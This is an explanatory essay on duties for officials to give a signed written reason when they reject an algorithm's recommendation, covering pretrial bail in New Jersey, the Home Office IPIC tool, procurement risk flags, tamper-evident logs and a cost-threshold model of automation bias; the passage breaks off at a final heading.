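# Requiring officials to explain in writing why they reject an algorithm's recommendation

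## How a duty to explain an override works

A recommendation tool is software that scores, ranks or flags a case to suggest a decision to the person responsible for making it. Courts use such tools for people awaiting trial, child-protection agencies use them to sort calls about possible neglect, and immigration authorities and hospitals have their own. The responsible person can usually decide against the recommendation, which is called an override. Some institutions accept an override only if that person records an explanation, the override reason, under their own name. Supporters of this requirement want to stop officials from quietly ignoring good evidence. Critics say it pushes officials to agree with the machine, fills files with empty reasons or puts the blame on the wrong person.

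An invented case has all the parts. T. Marsh is a pretrial officer who decides each evening which newly arrested people stay in jail until their first hearing. The police bring in a man whom they have charged with damaging his former partner's car. The recommendation tool works from his age, the charge, his convictions and his record of coming to court. It puts him at 2 on a scale of 1 to 6 and recommends release with a weekly telephone check. Marsh is about to agree when the arresting officer plays her a voicemail from that afternoon, in which the man threatens the former partner. The tool has no field for voicemails. Marsh selects "detain", and because her choice differs from the recommendation, the case software will not close the file until she enters a reason. She picks one from a list, types a few sentences below it and signs with her staff login. Her supervisor reads the entry and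 signs as well. The finished record has five lines:

- Tool's recommendation: release, weekly telephone check (risk 2 of 6).
- Decision: detain until first hearing.
- Reason: information the tool did not have. Voicemail to former partner, 3.05 p.m. today, threatens to "come round and finish this". He says he still has a key to her flat. I heard the recording.
- Decided by: T. Marsh, pretrial officer, 12 March, 5.42 p.m.
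- Countersigned by: A. Kowalski, supervisor, 12 March, 6.10 p.m.

Two days later the man's lawyer reads the record and asks a judge to release him. The judge listens to the voicemail, learns from the former partner that she changed her lock in January, and releases the man on condition that he stay away from her street. At the monthly review Kowalski brings up the changed lock with Marsh, because one phone call that evening would have revealed the change.

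The layout follows a four-field note for jails in *When AI informs the decision*, by Fleming and Broaddus, whose firm helps agencies document decisions. They illustrate the note with a completed example from "Greenriver County Correctional Facility", a fictional jail based on experiences from several facilities. Its figures, about 30 intakes a month with four to six overrides, are plausible but were not measured at a real jail.

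### The parts of the mechanism

The duty applies when an official's decision differs from the recommendation, so somebody has to define in advance what counts as a difference. That can be hard. New Jersey's pretrial tool, as described in *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2017), uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record to produce two scores from one to six, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity. A separate set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. The most severe recommendation used to read "Release Not Recommended", followed by the conditions to impose if the judge released the defendant anyway. A judge who released a defendant on those conditions could reasonably wonder whether that was an override. The appellate judges suspected that this wording had led the trial judge to leave out the explanation.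 By the time they ruled, the court administration had removed the conditions from that recommendation.

The reason field can be a list, a box for free text, or both, as on Marsh's screen. An officer can choose from a list in seconds, and a supervisor can count how often each reason comes up. But a judge can't check "information the tool did not have" unless the officer also writes down what the information was, such as the voicemail and its time. Fleming and Broaddus want the officer to write a sentence or two giving a specific fact, observation or concern, and to do so when making the decision rather than later. They think the whole note should take less than two minutes. At review, the supervisor considers whether somebody outside the room could understand the decision from the note.

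The signature ties the reason to one person. This addresses the problem of many hands, which Bovens discusses in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government. The problem is that so many people handle a decision that an outsider cannot work out who contributed what. Marsh's login shows who chose to detain the man, but not who chose the tool's inputs or who left threats out of them.

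A countersignature is approval of an override by a second person, usually a supervisor. An agency can reserve it for the overrides that worry it most. Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, does this on its child-protection hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. If the county's tool scores any child on the call 18 or more out of 20 for the risk of removal from home, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

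Once written, the note has to be preserved. Fleming and Broaddus suggest attaching it to the file that already holds the tool's output, because a vendor's logs typically record what the tool recommended but not what the officer considered. They warn that a note with no set place in the records tends to disappear within a few weeks. A more elaborate system keeps a tamper-evident log, which lets a checker detect any later change or deletion.

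### The later reader and the consequence

None of this amounts to accountability until somebody reads the record. Accountability here means having to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and act on that judgment. This definition, condensed from Bovens, is narrower than the everyday word. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement for holding them to account. A duty to explain overrides is a mechanism. If Marsh's agency published all her notes on its website, that would be transparency but not accountability, since no particular reader would have the task of scrutinising them.

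A superior, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a parliament may read the explanation, and they look for different things. In the Greenriver story, the judge wants to know whether the man should be in jail. Kowalski, reading a month of notes together, can see whether overrides cluster. A jump from the usual four to six a month to twelve from one officer or shift would be a reason for a conversation.

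For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely supplying information because consequences are possible, even if none follow. These consequences include fines, disciplinary measures, bad publicity and a forum's power to block or amend the decision. The New Jersey courts have used this power to block or amend. In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.*, a 20-year-old man was charged with attempted sexual assault on a child. He scored only one and two out of six, partly because the tool leaves out juvenile records and his serious offences were all juvenile. The recommendation was still against release. The New Jersey Courts list sexual assault among the charges that lead to such a recommendation whatever the score. The trial judge released him to home detention with electronic monitoring and did not explain in writing why he should not stay in jail.

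The appellate judges ordered a written statement of reasons. It arrived two days later, repeated that the prosecution had not met its burden of proof and cited the low scores again, but did not mention the recommendation. The appellate judges then sent the case back for reconsideration, partly because of this omission and partly because of gaps in the evidence. They held that a judge may reject the recommendation but may not ignore it, and must give written reasons for departing from it, even if a computer generates the recommendation automatically. A few months later, in a brief order in *State v. Baker* (2017), the Supreme Court of New Jersey returned a case to the trial court solely because this explanation was missing.

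Both rulings affected the decision without punishing the judge, and both came only after prosecutors had appealed. Marsh's software works earlier because it won't let her finish without an entry, but it can detect only an empty field. It would have accepted the statement in C.W., and a reader had to notice that the statement left out the one thing it was required to explain.

It is harder to decide how severe the consequences for the official should be. Fleming and Broaddus describe two Greenriver officers who wrote little more than "gut feeling" because an earlier employer had used a similar form to build a disciplinary case against a colleague. Their notes improved after a supervisor promised that reviewers were looking for patterns and would not punish a well-reasoned override. The story is a composite and is weak evidence, but the fear is plausible. The promise also has limits, because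 Fleming and Broaddus expect the same notes to appear in audits and lawsuits, whose outcomes the supervisor cannot control.

### One-sided and two-sided duties

If Marsh had agreed with the tool, she would have clicked once and moved on to the next file. She has a one-sided duty, which requires a reason for rejecting the recommendation but not for accepting it. A two-sided duty requires officials to record their reasoning either way. Under that rule, Marsh would have had to explain a release too, in a statement with her name on it that either mentioned the voicemail or left it out.

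Actual law can mix the two. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning court administration* (2014), the statute behind both court cases, has a one-sided rule in its section on release. A court that departs from the risk-assessment recommendation when it chooses a method of release or sets conditions must explain why in the release document. The rule applies to a judge who releases someone against the recommendation, as in C.W., or who sets stricter or milder conditions than the tool suggested. A judge who releases a defendant as recommended does not have to explain the decision under that section.

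Detention falls under a different section, which requires written findings of fact and written reasons in every pretrial detention order, whatever the tool recommended. A New Jersey judge who detained Marsh's man would owe reasons even if the tool had recommended jail. Judges must therefore always explain detention, but they must explain a release decision only when it departs from the recommendation. The duty to explain detention seems meant to protect the defendant's liberty, while the duty to explain departures seems meant to keep judges from rejecting the tool's advice without explanation.

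### Two opposite errors

Whether a one-sided duty helps depends largely on which mistake officials are likely to make. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, divides it into errors of omission and errors of commission. Marsh would make an error of omission if she never asked the arresting officer about threats because the tool had raised no flag, and an error of commission if she had the voicemail in front of her but released the man because of the score. Green's examples include London police who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

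Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Marsh would show it if she detained everyone the tool rated as low risk because it had once recommended release for a man who then attacked a witness, even though its record was better than hers. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as reading cockpit instruments, where a correct answer already exists, and aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong. Pretrial detention depends on such forecasts, so there is some reason to expect aversion there. But the same office, or even the same person, can make both errors.

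An official who overrides an algorithm is not necessarily averse to using it. Marsh, for example, did not dispute the tool's calculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a call worker may trust a score and still set it aside, because the risk it measures is only one of the things that matter in the case.

A one-sided duty adds work to overriding and none to agreeing. This usefully discourages an official who is averse to the algorithm from overriding it too readily, since she has to find a reason she can defend to somebody else. But it encourages an official who already tends to rely on the algorithm to do so even more, because agreeing becomes quicker as well as more comfortable. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier finding that social accountability reduces automation bias. That finding does not transfer straightforwardly to a one-sided duty, because an official who answers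 only for her overrides can avoid questions by agreeing. It fits a two-sided duty better, though officials would then have to write explanations for agreeing too.

### What "incorruptible" can mean

Somebody who calls a system of this kind incorruptible may be talking about the record, the official or the reviewer.

An incorruptible record is one that nobody can alter unnoticed. The stored record meets this standard, particularly if it is a tamper-evident log. If Marsh went back after the judge's ruling and added a line about having telephoned the former partner, a checker could detect the change. A paper note in a folder offers much weaker protection. Even a perfect log can't show whether the recorded reason was true.

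The duty is supposed to prevent an official from discarding evidence as a favour without leaving a trace. Suppose the tool recommends against releasing a friend's son and Marsh releases him. She can still do the favour, but the override triggers the duty, so she must commit to an explanation in the reason field and sign it. She can do other favours without a trace, because a one-sided duty applies only when she goes against the tool. If the friend's son is the man with the voicemail, Marsh can accept the recommendation to release him and not mention the recording.

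Neither the form nor the log can keep the reviewer honest. A countersignature helps somewhat, because two people have to go along with a favour instead of one. But Kowalski works for the same agency as Marsh and depends on her to keep the evening shift running, and if he also conducts the monthly review, he is checking overrides that he has already approved. Protection against capture has to come from choosing a later reader outside the agency, such as a court, audit office or ombudsman, and from that reader's power to act. In both New Jersey cases, prosecutors took the matter to a higher court. In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.*, the appellate judges demanded the missing statement on their own initiative, on the day the prosecutors asked for leave to appeal.

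## The case for making each override a signed decision

Supporters of the duty accept that the tool can be wrong, and their argument starts from a case in which following it would be absurd. The psychologist Paul Meehl described the case in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of formulas. A formula predicts very accurately whether a certain man will go to the cinema each week. Then somebody finds out that he has just broken his leg. The formula takes no account of broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it, and anyone sensible would ignore its prediction that week. A "broken-leg case" is therefore one in which a rare, decisive fact missing from the tool makes it right to override it. Marsh, the pretrial officer in the invented case, thought she had found one when she heard the voicemail.

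### Too many broken legs

Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, returned to the example in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). By then a few researchers had shown clinicians a formula's conclusion and let them depart from it. In every study, the clinicians would have done better overall by always following the formula. They found too many exceptions, and more of their departures were wrong than right. Dawes, Faust and Meehl suspected that clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it less often, but thought that nobody had studied this properly. Supporters see a duty to state the exception as a way to get officials to override less often.

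Officials who decide on release are tempted, as clinicians are, to override a formula. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with the example of parole in Pennsylvania. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counts 136 studies and finds that clinicians did better than formulas in no more than 5 per cent of them. This is weaker evidence against overrides than it sounds, because many of the other studies ended in a draw, and an official who can override has the formula's result as well as her own judgment.

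For Marsh's overrides to improve on the tool's results, the duty would have to deter bad overrides much more than good ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the tool is right in 80 of 100 cases and that Marsh overrides it in 15, correcting a mistake in five and making one in the other ten. She is then right in 75 cases, five fewer than if she had always agreed with the tool. Now suppose that having to sign a reason deters eight of the ten bad overrides and one of the five good ones. She is right in 82 cases, two more than the tool. But if the extra work deters four-fifths of her overrides regardless of quality, she makes one good override and two bad ones and is right in 79 cases. That is better than 75 but still worse than never overriding.

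So the duty has to stop bad overrides more often than good ones, not just make overriding rare. Supporters expect this because a real broken leg is easy to write down, and anyone can check a reason like "He is in a cast." An official who has to sign "Something about him worried me" may notice how little information it contains. The expectation is reasonable, though weaker for a skilled official who has noticed something real and can't put it into words. Marsh's voicemail falls in between. Anyone could listen to it, but a threat is weaker evidence against a peaceful week than a broken leg is against a trip to the cinema, and the changed lock weakened it further.

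An older objection is that group statistics do not apply to individuals. Meehl's book quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who called it a "fatal non-sequitur" to reason that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. Many officials probably feel the same about the person in front of them. The duty to explain lets them act on that feeling if they can name what sets this person apart from the group. If they can't, 80 per cent is still the best estimate available.

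### What a written reason commits its author to

Lawyers have their own grounds for wanting written reasons. Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. If Marsh writes only "detain", her decision applies only to that man. If she writes that she detained him because he threatened the alleged victim that afternoon, she relies on the principle that a threat made on the day of arrest is a ground for detention, and she commits herself, at least provisionally, to applying it next time. When a man with a well-connected uncle is brought in after making a similar threat, she must either detain him too or explain the difference.

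This makes the reason testable. A reviewer who knows nothing about the first man can ask whether the principle is good, whether the facts fit it and whether Marsh follows it in other cases. Judges face such questions about their written opinions, and Schauer discusses giving reasons in that context in his later book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. A reviewer can ask the same questions about a two-line note in a jail file. Even a poor reason is useful. An officer who writes that a man "seemed agitated" has in effect claimed that agitation justifies a night in jail, and a supervisor can point out that most people are agitated when the police arrest them.

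Schauer also saw a drawback in this, since anyone who gives a reason commits herself on cases she has not yet seen. A principle based on one alarming voicemail may fit the next ten badly. The drawback is smaller for Marsh than for an appellate judge, because her note does not bind other officers and she can write a better reason the following week, if she is willing to admit that she changed her mind.

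The person affected by the decision also has an interest in the reason. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, argued in *Reasoned Administration* (2007) that officials who exercise power over people without giving reasons treat them as objects rather than as people who can reason for themselves. A written reason also helps the person contest the decision. In Marsh's case, the man's lawyer could ask the judge to listen to the voicemail because the note mentioned it. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes what happens without such a note. In March 2025 the US State Department announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke", under which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The press reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students the evidence or grounds, or explain how officials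 were using the tool, so the students had nothing to rebut.

But a duty to explain only disagreements with the tool would have done little for these students, because an official who revoked a visa based on the tool's flag was agreeing with it. The legal tradition thus supports a broader duty than many advocates propose, since a person who loses a visa or is detained overnight needs reasons whether or not the official agreed with the software.

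Supporters of the one-sided version can answer that the agency has already justified following the tool. If it chose the tool carefully and published its grounds, an official who agrees is relying on those grounds, and only a departure needs further justification. This is a good answer where the agency has done that work, but *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that agencies usually have. It cites a study that requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 American states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County, supplied the algorithm and details of its development. Most of the agencies had no record even of the problem the software was meant to solve. In Wisconsin, a defendant challenged the use of risk software in his sentencing up to the state's highest court, and the judges never managed to establish how the software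 took account of gender.

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat the choice of such a system as a policy decision. US administrative law prohibits arbitrary action, so the agency would then have to deliberate with expert help and explain its reasoning. Where the agency has not done this, Marsh's few sentences may be the only reasoning in the file that a defendant can read and dispute.

### The rule in New Jersey

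Under New Jersey law, a court whose release decision departs from the recommendation "shall provide an explanation". The legislature enacted this clause in a 2014 act, and it is now in section 2A:162-23 of the state's statutes. Justia's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021) prints the clause exactly as enacted, and Counsel Stack's *New Jersey Statutes § 2A:162-23* (2026) still lists the section with the same heading and opening.

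The clause makes most sense alongside the act's requirement that a court consider the risk assessment before making any release decision. That decision is due within 48 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail. A duty to consider something is hard to enforce, because a judge who ignored the assessment can sign the same order as one who weighed it carefully. The written explanation gives a later reader some way to tell whether the judge considered the assessment, at least when the judge departs from the recommendation. It also reaches the defendant, because it goes in the same document as the conditions of release.

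The clause is less demanding than the act's section on detention, which requires findings of fact as well as reasons. It sets no minimum content for the explanation and no consequence for omitting it. Appellate judges have had to set both, as they did in C.W.'s case.

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018) shows how others can use a stated reason. Police had accused Mercedes of shooting another driver after a dispute on the road. A month later they stopped him in a different car and found 349 bags of heroin in it. The state's pretrial service prepared an assessment for each set of charges, and both recommended against release. The trial judge released him under supervision anyway and explained why, so the higher court could examine the explanation point by point.

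The Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge that the second assessment was wrong to count the shooting as a pending charge at the time of the heroin offence. That assessment gave Mercedes 6 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, compared with 4 in the first, and the judge attributed much of its high scoring to the mistake. But the Supreme Court found fault with the judge's other reasons. The judge had treated two drug convictions as one because Mercedes was sentenced for both on the same day. The judge had also given little weight to nine missed court dates, most of them old, which the Supreme Court thought formed a troubling pattern. And the judge had discounted the drug evidence because of doubts about an informant, a question normally left to a later stage. The Supreme Court could not tell how far these points had affected the outcome, so it sent the case back and kept Mercedes's release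 on hold.

The case illustrates supporters' argument well. The trial judge's override contained a real correction of the tool and several questionable judgments, and the higher court could separate them because the judge had stated them. If the judge had ordered release without giving reasons, the higher court would have had to accept or reject the override as a whole.

The companion case raises a difficulty for the broken-leg argument. Hassan Travis, whom police had charged with first-degree robbery, received the lowest possible risk score, 1 out of 6, for both missing court and committing a new crime. As in C.W., the recommendation was still against release because of the charge. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a recommendation based only on the charge can't justify detention by itself, unless the charge is murder or a crime punishable by life imprisonment. The legislature later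 expanded these policy-driven recommendations. Under the amendments set out in *Directive #08-22*, pretrial services must now recommend against release for specified offences under the Graves Act, the state's sentencing law for gun crimes.

That amendment widened the duty to explain without changing its wording, because a judge who releases one of these defendants now goes against a recommendation. But Meehl's evidence concerns statistical forecasts, and this recommendation is not one. The legislature may still have good reasons to make judges explain themselves in gun cases, but those reasons can't come from research on the accuracy of formulas.

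### Warnings that disappear

Another argument for signed overrides concerns corrupt officials, and public purchasing illustrates it more clearly than bail. Suppose a town invites bids to resurface its roads, and its software flags the winning bid because two of the three bidders share a telephone number, which may mean that one firm is behind both bids. Without a rule requiring a written explanation, an official who has taken money from the winner can award the contract as usual. An auditor who arrives two years later may be unable to tell whether he ignored the flag, misunderstood it or never saw it, and the official can claim whichever suits him.

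Now suppose the software won't complete the award until he dismisses the flag with a reason under his own name. He writes, "Number belongs to a shared business centre. Confirmed with the manager, 4 June." If that is true, it protects him when a losing bidder complains. If it is false, the auditor can find out with one phone call, and has caught him in a written lie rather than an oversight. The duty can't stop him from taking the bribe, but it removes the easiest way to earn it, which was to ignore the flag and plead carelessness later.

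Requiring a signed reason also helps honest officials whose superiors pressure them. A manager who wants a flag dismissed can no longer just hint at it and leave the rest to someone junior. He has to find a person willing to sign a false reason, and if the rules require a countersignature, he may have to sign it himself. Junior staff can refuse politely by asking the manager what they should write.

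Governments already use software that raises flags of this kind. The European Commission offers a risk-scoring tool called Arachne to the authorities that manage EU funds, and Ukraine's state auditors use automatic risk indicators to pick out purchases on Prozorro, the national procurement platform. A flag gives an auditor grounds to look more closely but does not prove fraud, so officials must be free to dismiss mistaken ones. Using such software does not mean requiring a signed reason for each dismissal. The argument for that requirement is about how it would change a corrupt official's options, and it includes no estimate of how much bribery the requirement would prevent.

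Requiring officials to explain only their overrides suits procurement better than most settings, because an official who wants to help a crooked bidder will usually need to dismiss a warning. But the requirement doesn't constrain an official who wants to get rid of an honest bidder that the software has flagged by mistake, since he can uphold the flag, disqualify the firm and write nothing.

### What many files show together

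A reviewer can learn much more from an official's overrides together than from any one of them. An official might dismiss eleven flags in a year, nine of them for the same contractor and all in nearly the same words, with a plausible reason in each file. Reviewers can see this pattern only if the records share a format and name the official.

In a large court system, signed explanations would let someone find out how often judges go against the algorithm's recommendation, which judges do so most and what reasons they give. In the first year of New Jersey's bail reform, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court, prosecutors asked for detention in 19,366 cases. Judges held hearings in 14,016 of them and ordered detention in 57.4 per cent of those hearings. These totals do not show how judges treated the recommendations, and appeals reach only some of the decisions.

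Whoever counts the overrides has to be careful with small numbers. Suppose that officers in Marsh's agency override 15 per cent of recommendations on average. An officer with 200 cases would be expected to override about 30, and chance alone would typically move that figure by about five in either direction. (The standard deviation is the square root of 200 × 0.15 × 0.85, which is about 5.) If she overrode 60, chance would be a very poor explanation. An officer with 20 cases would be expected to override three, give or take 1.6, so five overrides would mean almost nothing. Even the officer with 60 overrides might have an innocent explanation. If she works Saturday nights, she may see more fights between couples and more threats that the tool has no field for.

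A pattern in the written reasons may point to a fault in the tool. If 40 of an agency's 60 overrides last year cited threats against a former partner, the agency should probably add a question about such threats. Without written reasons, the agency would know only that officers disagreed with the tool 60 times, and it might conclude that they needed more training.

Pamuk argues that the public needs a justification of the whole system, in terms ordinary people can understand, including who is responsible for how it distributes benefits and burdens. Override notes don't provide this, because each concerns one official's decision in a single case, but they can help people demand it. If a newspaper learned that officers had overridden the tool 40 times because the same fact was missing, it could ask the head of the agency why the fact was still missing.

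An agency could find the pattern without names by giving each officer a permanent code, and it could publish its figures using those codes. It would need the name afterwards, when somebody has to ask the officer about the pattern.

### A log that exposes later changes

All four arguments depend on the record remaining as the official signed it. The people with the strongest motive to alter it often work in the office that keeps it. A tamper-evident log links each entry to the one before, so that later changes can be detected.

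It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good method, nobody has a practical way to write a different text that matches a given fingerprint. Real fingerprints are often 64 characters long. The invented ones below have four.

| Entry | Text | Fingerprint of the entry before | Own fingerprint |
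|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.42 p.m. Marsh: detain, against recommendation. Voicemail threat, heard recording. | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 6.10 p.m. Kowalski: countersigned. | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 8.15 p.m. Marsh: release, against recommendation. Warrant is for another man of the same name. | b93a | 40d7 |

The software builds the log as follows:

1. It calculates the fingerprint of entry 1 from the text and the starting value 0000. The result is 7c1e.
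2. It copies 7c1e into entry 2 and calculates that entry's fingerprint from Kowalski's text and 7c1e together. The result is b93a.
3. It copies b93a into entry 3 and does the same again, which gives 40d7.

In general, the fingerprint of any entry is the hash of its own text joined to the fingerprint of the entry before it.

Suppose that after the judge's ruling Marsh adds "Telephoned former partner, no answer" to entry 1. A checker recalculates the fingerprint and gets e205, but entry 2 still carries 7c1e, so the checker knows that somebody has changed entry 1. If Marsh also writes e205 into entry 2, the fingerprint of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the one in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 doesn't work either, because entry 3 would still carry entry 2's fingerprint.

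Marsh could succeed by recalculating everything from entry 1 to the end. She probably can't do this from her own screen, but someone who controls the whole log can do it by computer in moments, and the new chain would be consistent. That person could also remove entry 3 without leaving a gap, since nothing comes after it.

The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else. At midnight the software could send 40d7 to the court clerk. If anyone later rewrites that evening's entries, the chain will end in a different fingerprint from the one the clerk holds. The clerk doesn't need to read the entries, so the agency doesn't have to send out confidential files. Somebody could still rewrite the evening's entries before midnight, so an agency worried about that can send the fingerprint every hour. The copy is no use if its holder answers to the person who controls the log.

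Fingerprints show that an entry has changed, but they can't restore the original wording, so the agency also needs a backup of the text. They can't show who typed an entry either. If a colleague used Marsh's login, the entry will appear under Marsh's name.

The chain would protect an invented voicemail just as well as a real one, so somebody would have to ask for the recording to find out if Marsh had made it up.

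The log also misses any override that isn't recorded as one. Marsh might telephone the jail and have a man released without opening the software. Or she might reduce his recorded convictions from three to one and run the tool again, so that it recommends what she already wants and she doesn't have to give a reason. An agency can guard against altered entries by logging every run of the tool, with the facts that the officer typed in. To find the telephone call, an auditor would have to compare the log with a list kept outside Marsh's office, such as the jail's register of arrivals and departures.

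## The objection that the duty pushes officials to agree

Marsh can accept a recommendation with one click, but has to write and sign a reason to reject one. Critics say this difference will lead her to agree with the tool in cases where she thinks it is probably wrong. That can happen if she gives any weight to her own effort, even if she isn't lazy or over-trusting. A short calculation gives some idea of how much the effort can matter.

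### How sure an official has to be

Suppose Marsh has read a file and thinks there is a probability p that the tool is wrong. Agreeing with a wrong recommendation causes a loss A. Overriding a correct one causes a loss R. Writing the reason costs her c in effort, measured on the same scale. Her two options then compare as follows:

- Agreeing has an expected loss of p × A.
- Overriding has an expected loss of (1 − p) × R, plus c.

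She overrides only if agreeing has the larger expected loss. Rearranged, this means that p must exceed (R + c)/(A + R).

The table shows this threshold when A and R are both 10. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real agency.

| Marsh's situation | Calculation | Threshold for overriding |
|---|---|---|
| She owes no reason | 10/20 | 0.5 |
| An override reason costs her 4 | 14/20 | 0.7 |
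| An override reason costs her 4, and a wrong override also brings personal blame of 5 | 19/25 | 0.76 |
| She owes a reason costing 4 whether she agrees or overrides, with no extra blame | 10/20 | 0.5 |

Marsh expects blame only for a wrong override, because her signature is on it, whereas she can blame the software if she wrongly agrees. This raises the threshold, with R at 15 instead of 10.

Suppose an official thinks the probability p that the tool is wrong is 0.6. Agreeing has an expected loss of 6 and overriding has an expected loss of 4, so she ought to override. If she has to write a reason for overriding, the effort adds 4 and brings the total to 8, so she agrees instead. This saves her the effort but raises the expected harm to other people by 2. The duty changes her decision only when p is between 0.5 and 0.7. Below that range she would have agreed anyway, and above it she still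 overrides and writes the reason.

The effort of 4 and the loss of 10 measure what Marsh feels, which is why they can be so close even though the note takes her two minutes and the man may spend a night in jail. If she felt his night in jail as he does, two minutes would hardly count and the threshold would stay close to 0.5. Suppose she never hears what became of people she was wrong to detain on the tool's advice, so that A feels like 3 to her while R stays at 10. Even without the duty, she would need to be 77 per cent sure before overriding. With the duty, the threshold is 14/13, which is more than 1, so she would agree even if she were certain that the tool was wrong. This happens whenever the effort of writing a reason is at least as large as the loss she feels from a wrong agreement. The objection is strongest in offices where nobody tells officials about their wrong agreements, and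 weaker in a courtroom, where the defendant has a lawyer who will complain.

The duty can also affect how closely Marsh reads. Suppose the tool is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and close reading turns up a warning sign in 25 files, of which the tool is wrong in 15. If she owes no reasons, she overrides the tool in all 25, correcting 15 mistakes and making ten, which leaves 15 wrong decisions instead of 20. If she owes a reason costing 4, she agrees with the tool in all 25, because the probability that it is wrong is 0.6, below her threshold of 0.7. Since close reading then gains her nothing, she may stop doing it after a few months, and she will also miss the rare file that contains a real broken leg. This is the error of omission that Green describes, and the tool's persuasiveness does not cause it.

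The formula leaves out a possible benefit of the duty, which is that an official who expects to write a reason may think harder before deciding. How much real judges do this is an empirical question. The formula also assumes that every official calculates carefully. Officials at the end of an evening shift do not, but fatigue would probably make the effort of writing weigh more in their decisions.

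### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The clearest real example of the design that critics have in mind comes from British immigration enforcement. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a recommendation tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). Home Office staff wrote a set of "business rules", each of which includes or excludes certain conditions to identify people for whom officials might consider a particular next step. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the software lists the cases in order. *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) reports this account, which the Home Office gave to the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator for data protection and freedom of information. The department also told the regulator that IPIC "is not trained", so it seems to be a set of hand-written rules rather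 than a statistical forecast of the kind Meehl studied.

People outside the Home Office know about the tool's design because someone requested caseworkers' training materials in October 2023. The department refused, arguing that migrants could use them to evade immigration controls. The requester complained to the regulator, and on 1 October 2024 the department released redacted user guides.

The Home Office's *IPIC Reporting and Offender Management (ROM) User Guide* (2023) is an online course with nine lessons. Its screenshots show a list of recommended tasks, with tabs that count how many an official has accepted, rejected or put on hold. An official who opens a task sees the person's name, reference numbers, date of birth, nationality and gender, beside buttons to accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

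The Guardian's *AI tool could influence Home Office immigration decisions, critics say* (2024) reported campaigners' fears that officials would rubber-stamp enforcement action against adults and children. According to a summary of the article by EIN, a British immigration-law information service, the manuals require officials who reject a recommendation to write an explanation and tick boxes about their reasons, but officials who accept it only have to click a button.

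Privacy International, a London charity that campaigns against the exploitation of personal data, had obtained the manuals through freedom-of-information requests. Its analysis, *Automating the hostile environment*, asks what would stop officials with heavy caseloads from accepting recommendations simply because accepting is less work. It also points out that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

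The charity counts the longer period for undoing a rejection as another push towards accepting, but in the formula it could have the opposite effect. If an official can still undo a rejection next week, a wrong rejection is less serious and R falls. If an acceptance becomes final sooner, a wrong one is more serious and A rises. With R at 8, A at 12 and the burden of giving a reason still at 4, the threshold would be 0.6 instead of 0.7. That assumes an official who thinks ahead about mistakes. Someone who mainly wants to clear the list may still prefer to accept, because a rejection stays open longer. The more definite harm is that an official who notices a wrong acceptance has less time to correct it. Since IPIC proposes enforcement action, a wrong acceptance is also more likely than a wrong rejection to hurt the migrant.

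#### What the tool recommends

How much harm an official does by wrongly accepting a recommendation depends on what IPIC recommends, and Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about that. Privacy International (2025) says the recommendations inform decisions including detention, removal, voluntary departure, emergency travel documents and the denial of services. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC suggests only which case a caseworker should take forward next. It said the tool does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and that officials do not use it for decisions to impose removal directions or bail conditions. But according to Privacy International, the training materials mention recommendations about people's bail conditions, returns and the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens kept their right to live in Britain after Brexit.

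The regulator sided with the Home Office on this point after reading the unredacted documents. If the department is right, wrongly accepting a recommendation may mean only that an official opens the wrong file first, so the extra work of rejecting one matters less. It still matters somewhat, because a case that officials never prioritise for removal is unlikely to end in removal that month.

The disagreement is more pressing because the records contain mistakes. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which the immigration system listed people with the wrong name, photograph or status. A rule meant to identify people without permission to stay will also flag someone whose permission is missing from the record. The caseworker then sees a page based on the same record, with nothing on it to suggest a problem, and has to look elsewhere to find a reason to write down for rejecting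 the recommendation.

#### The complaint and the Home Office's answer

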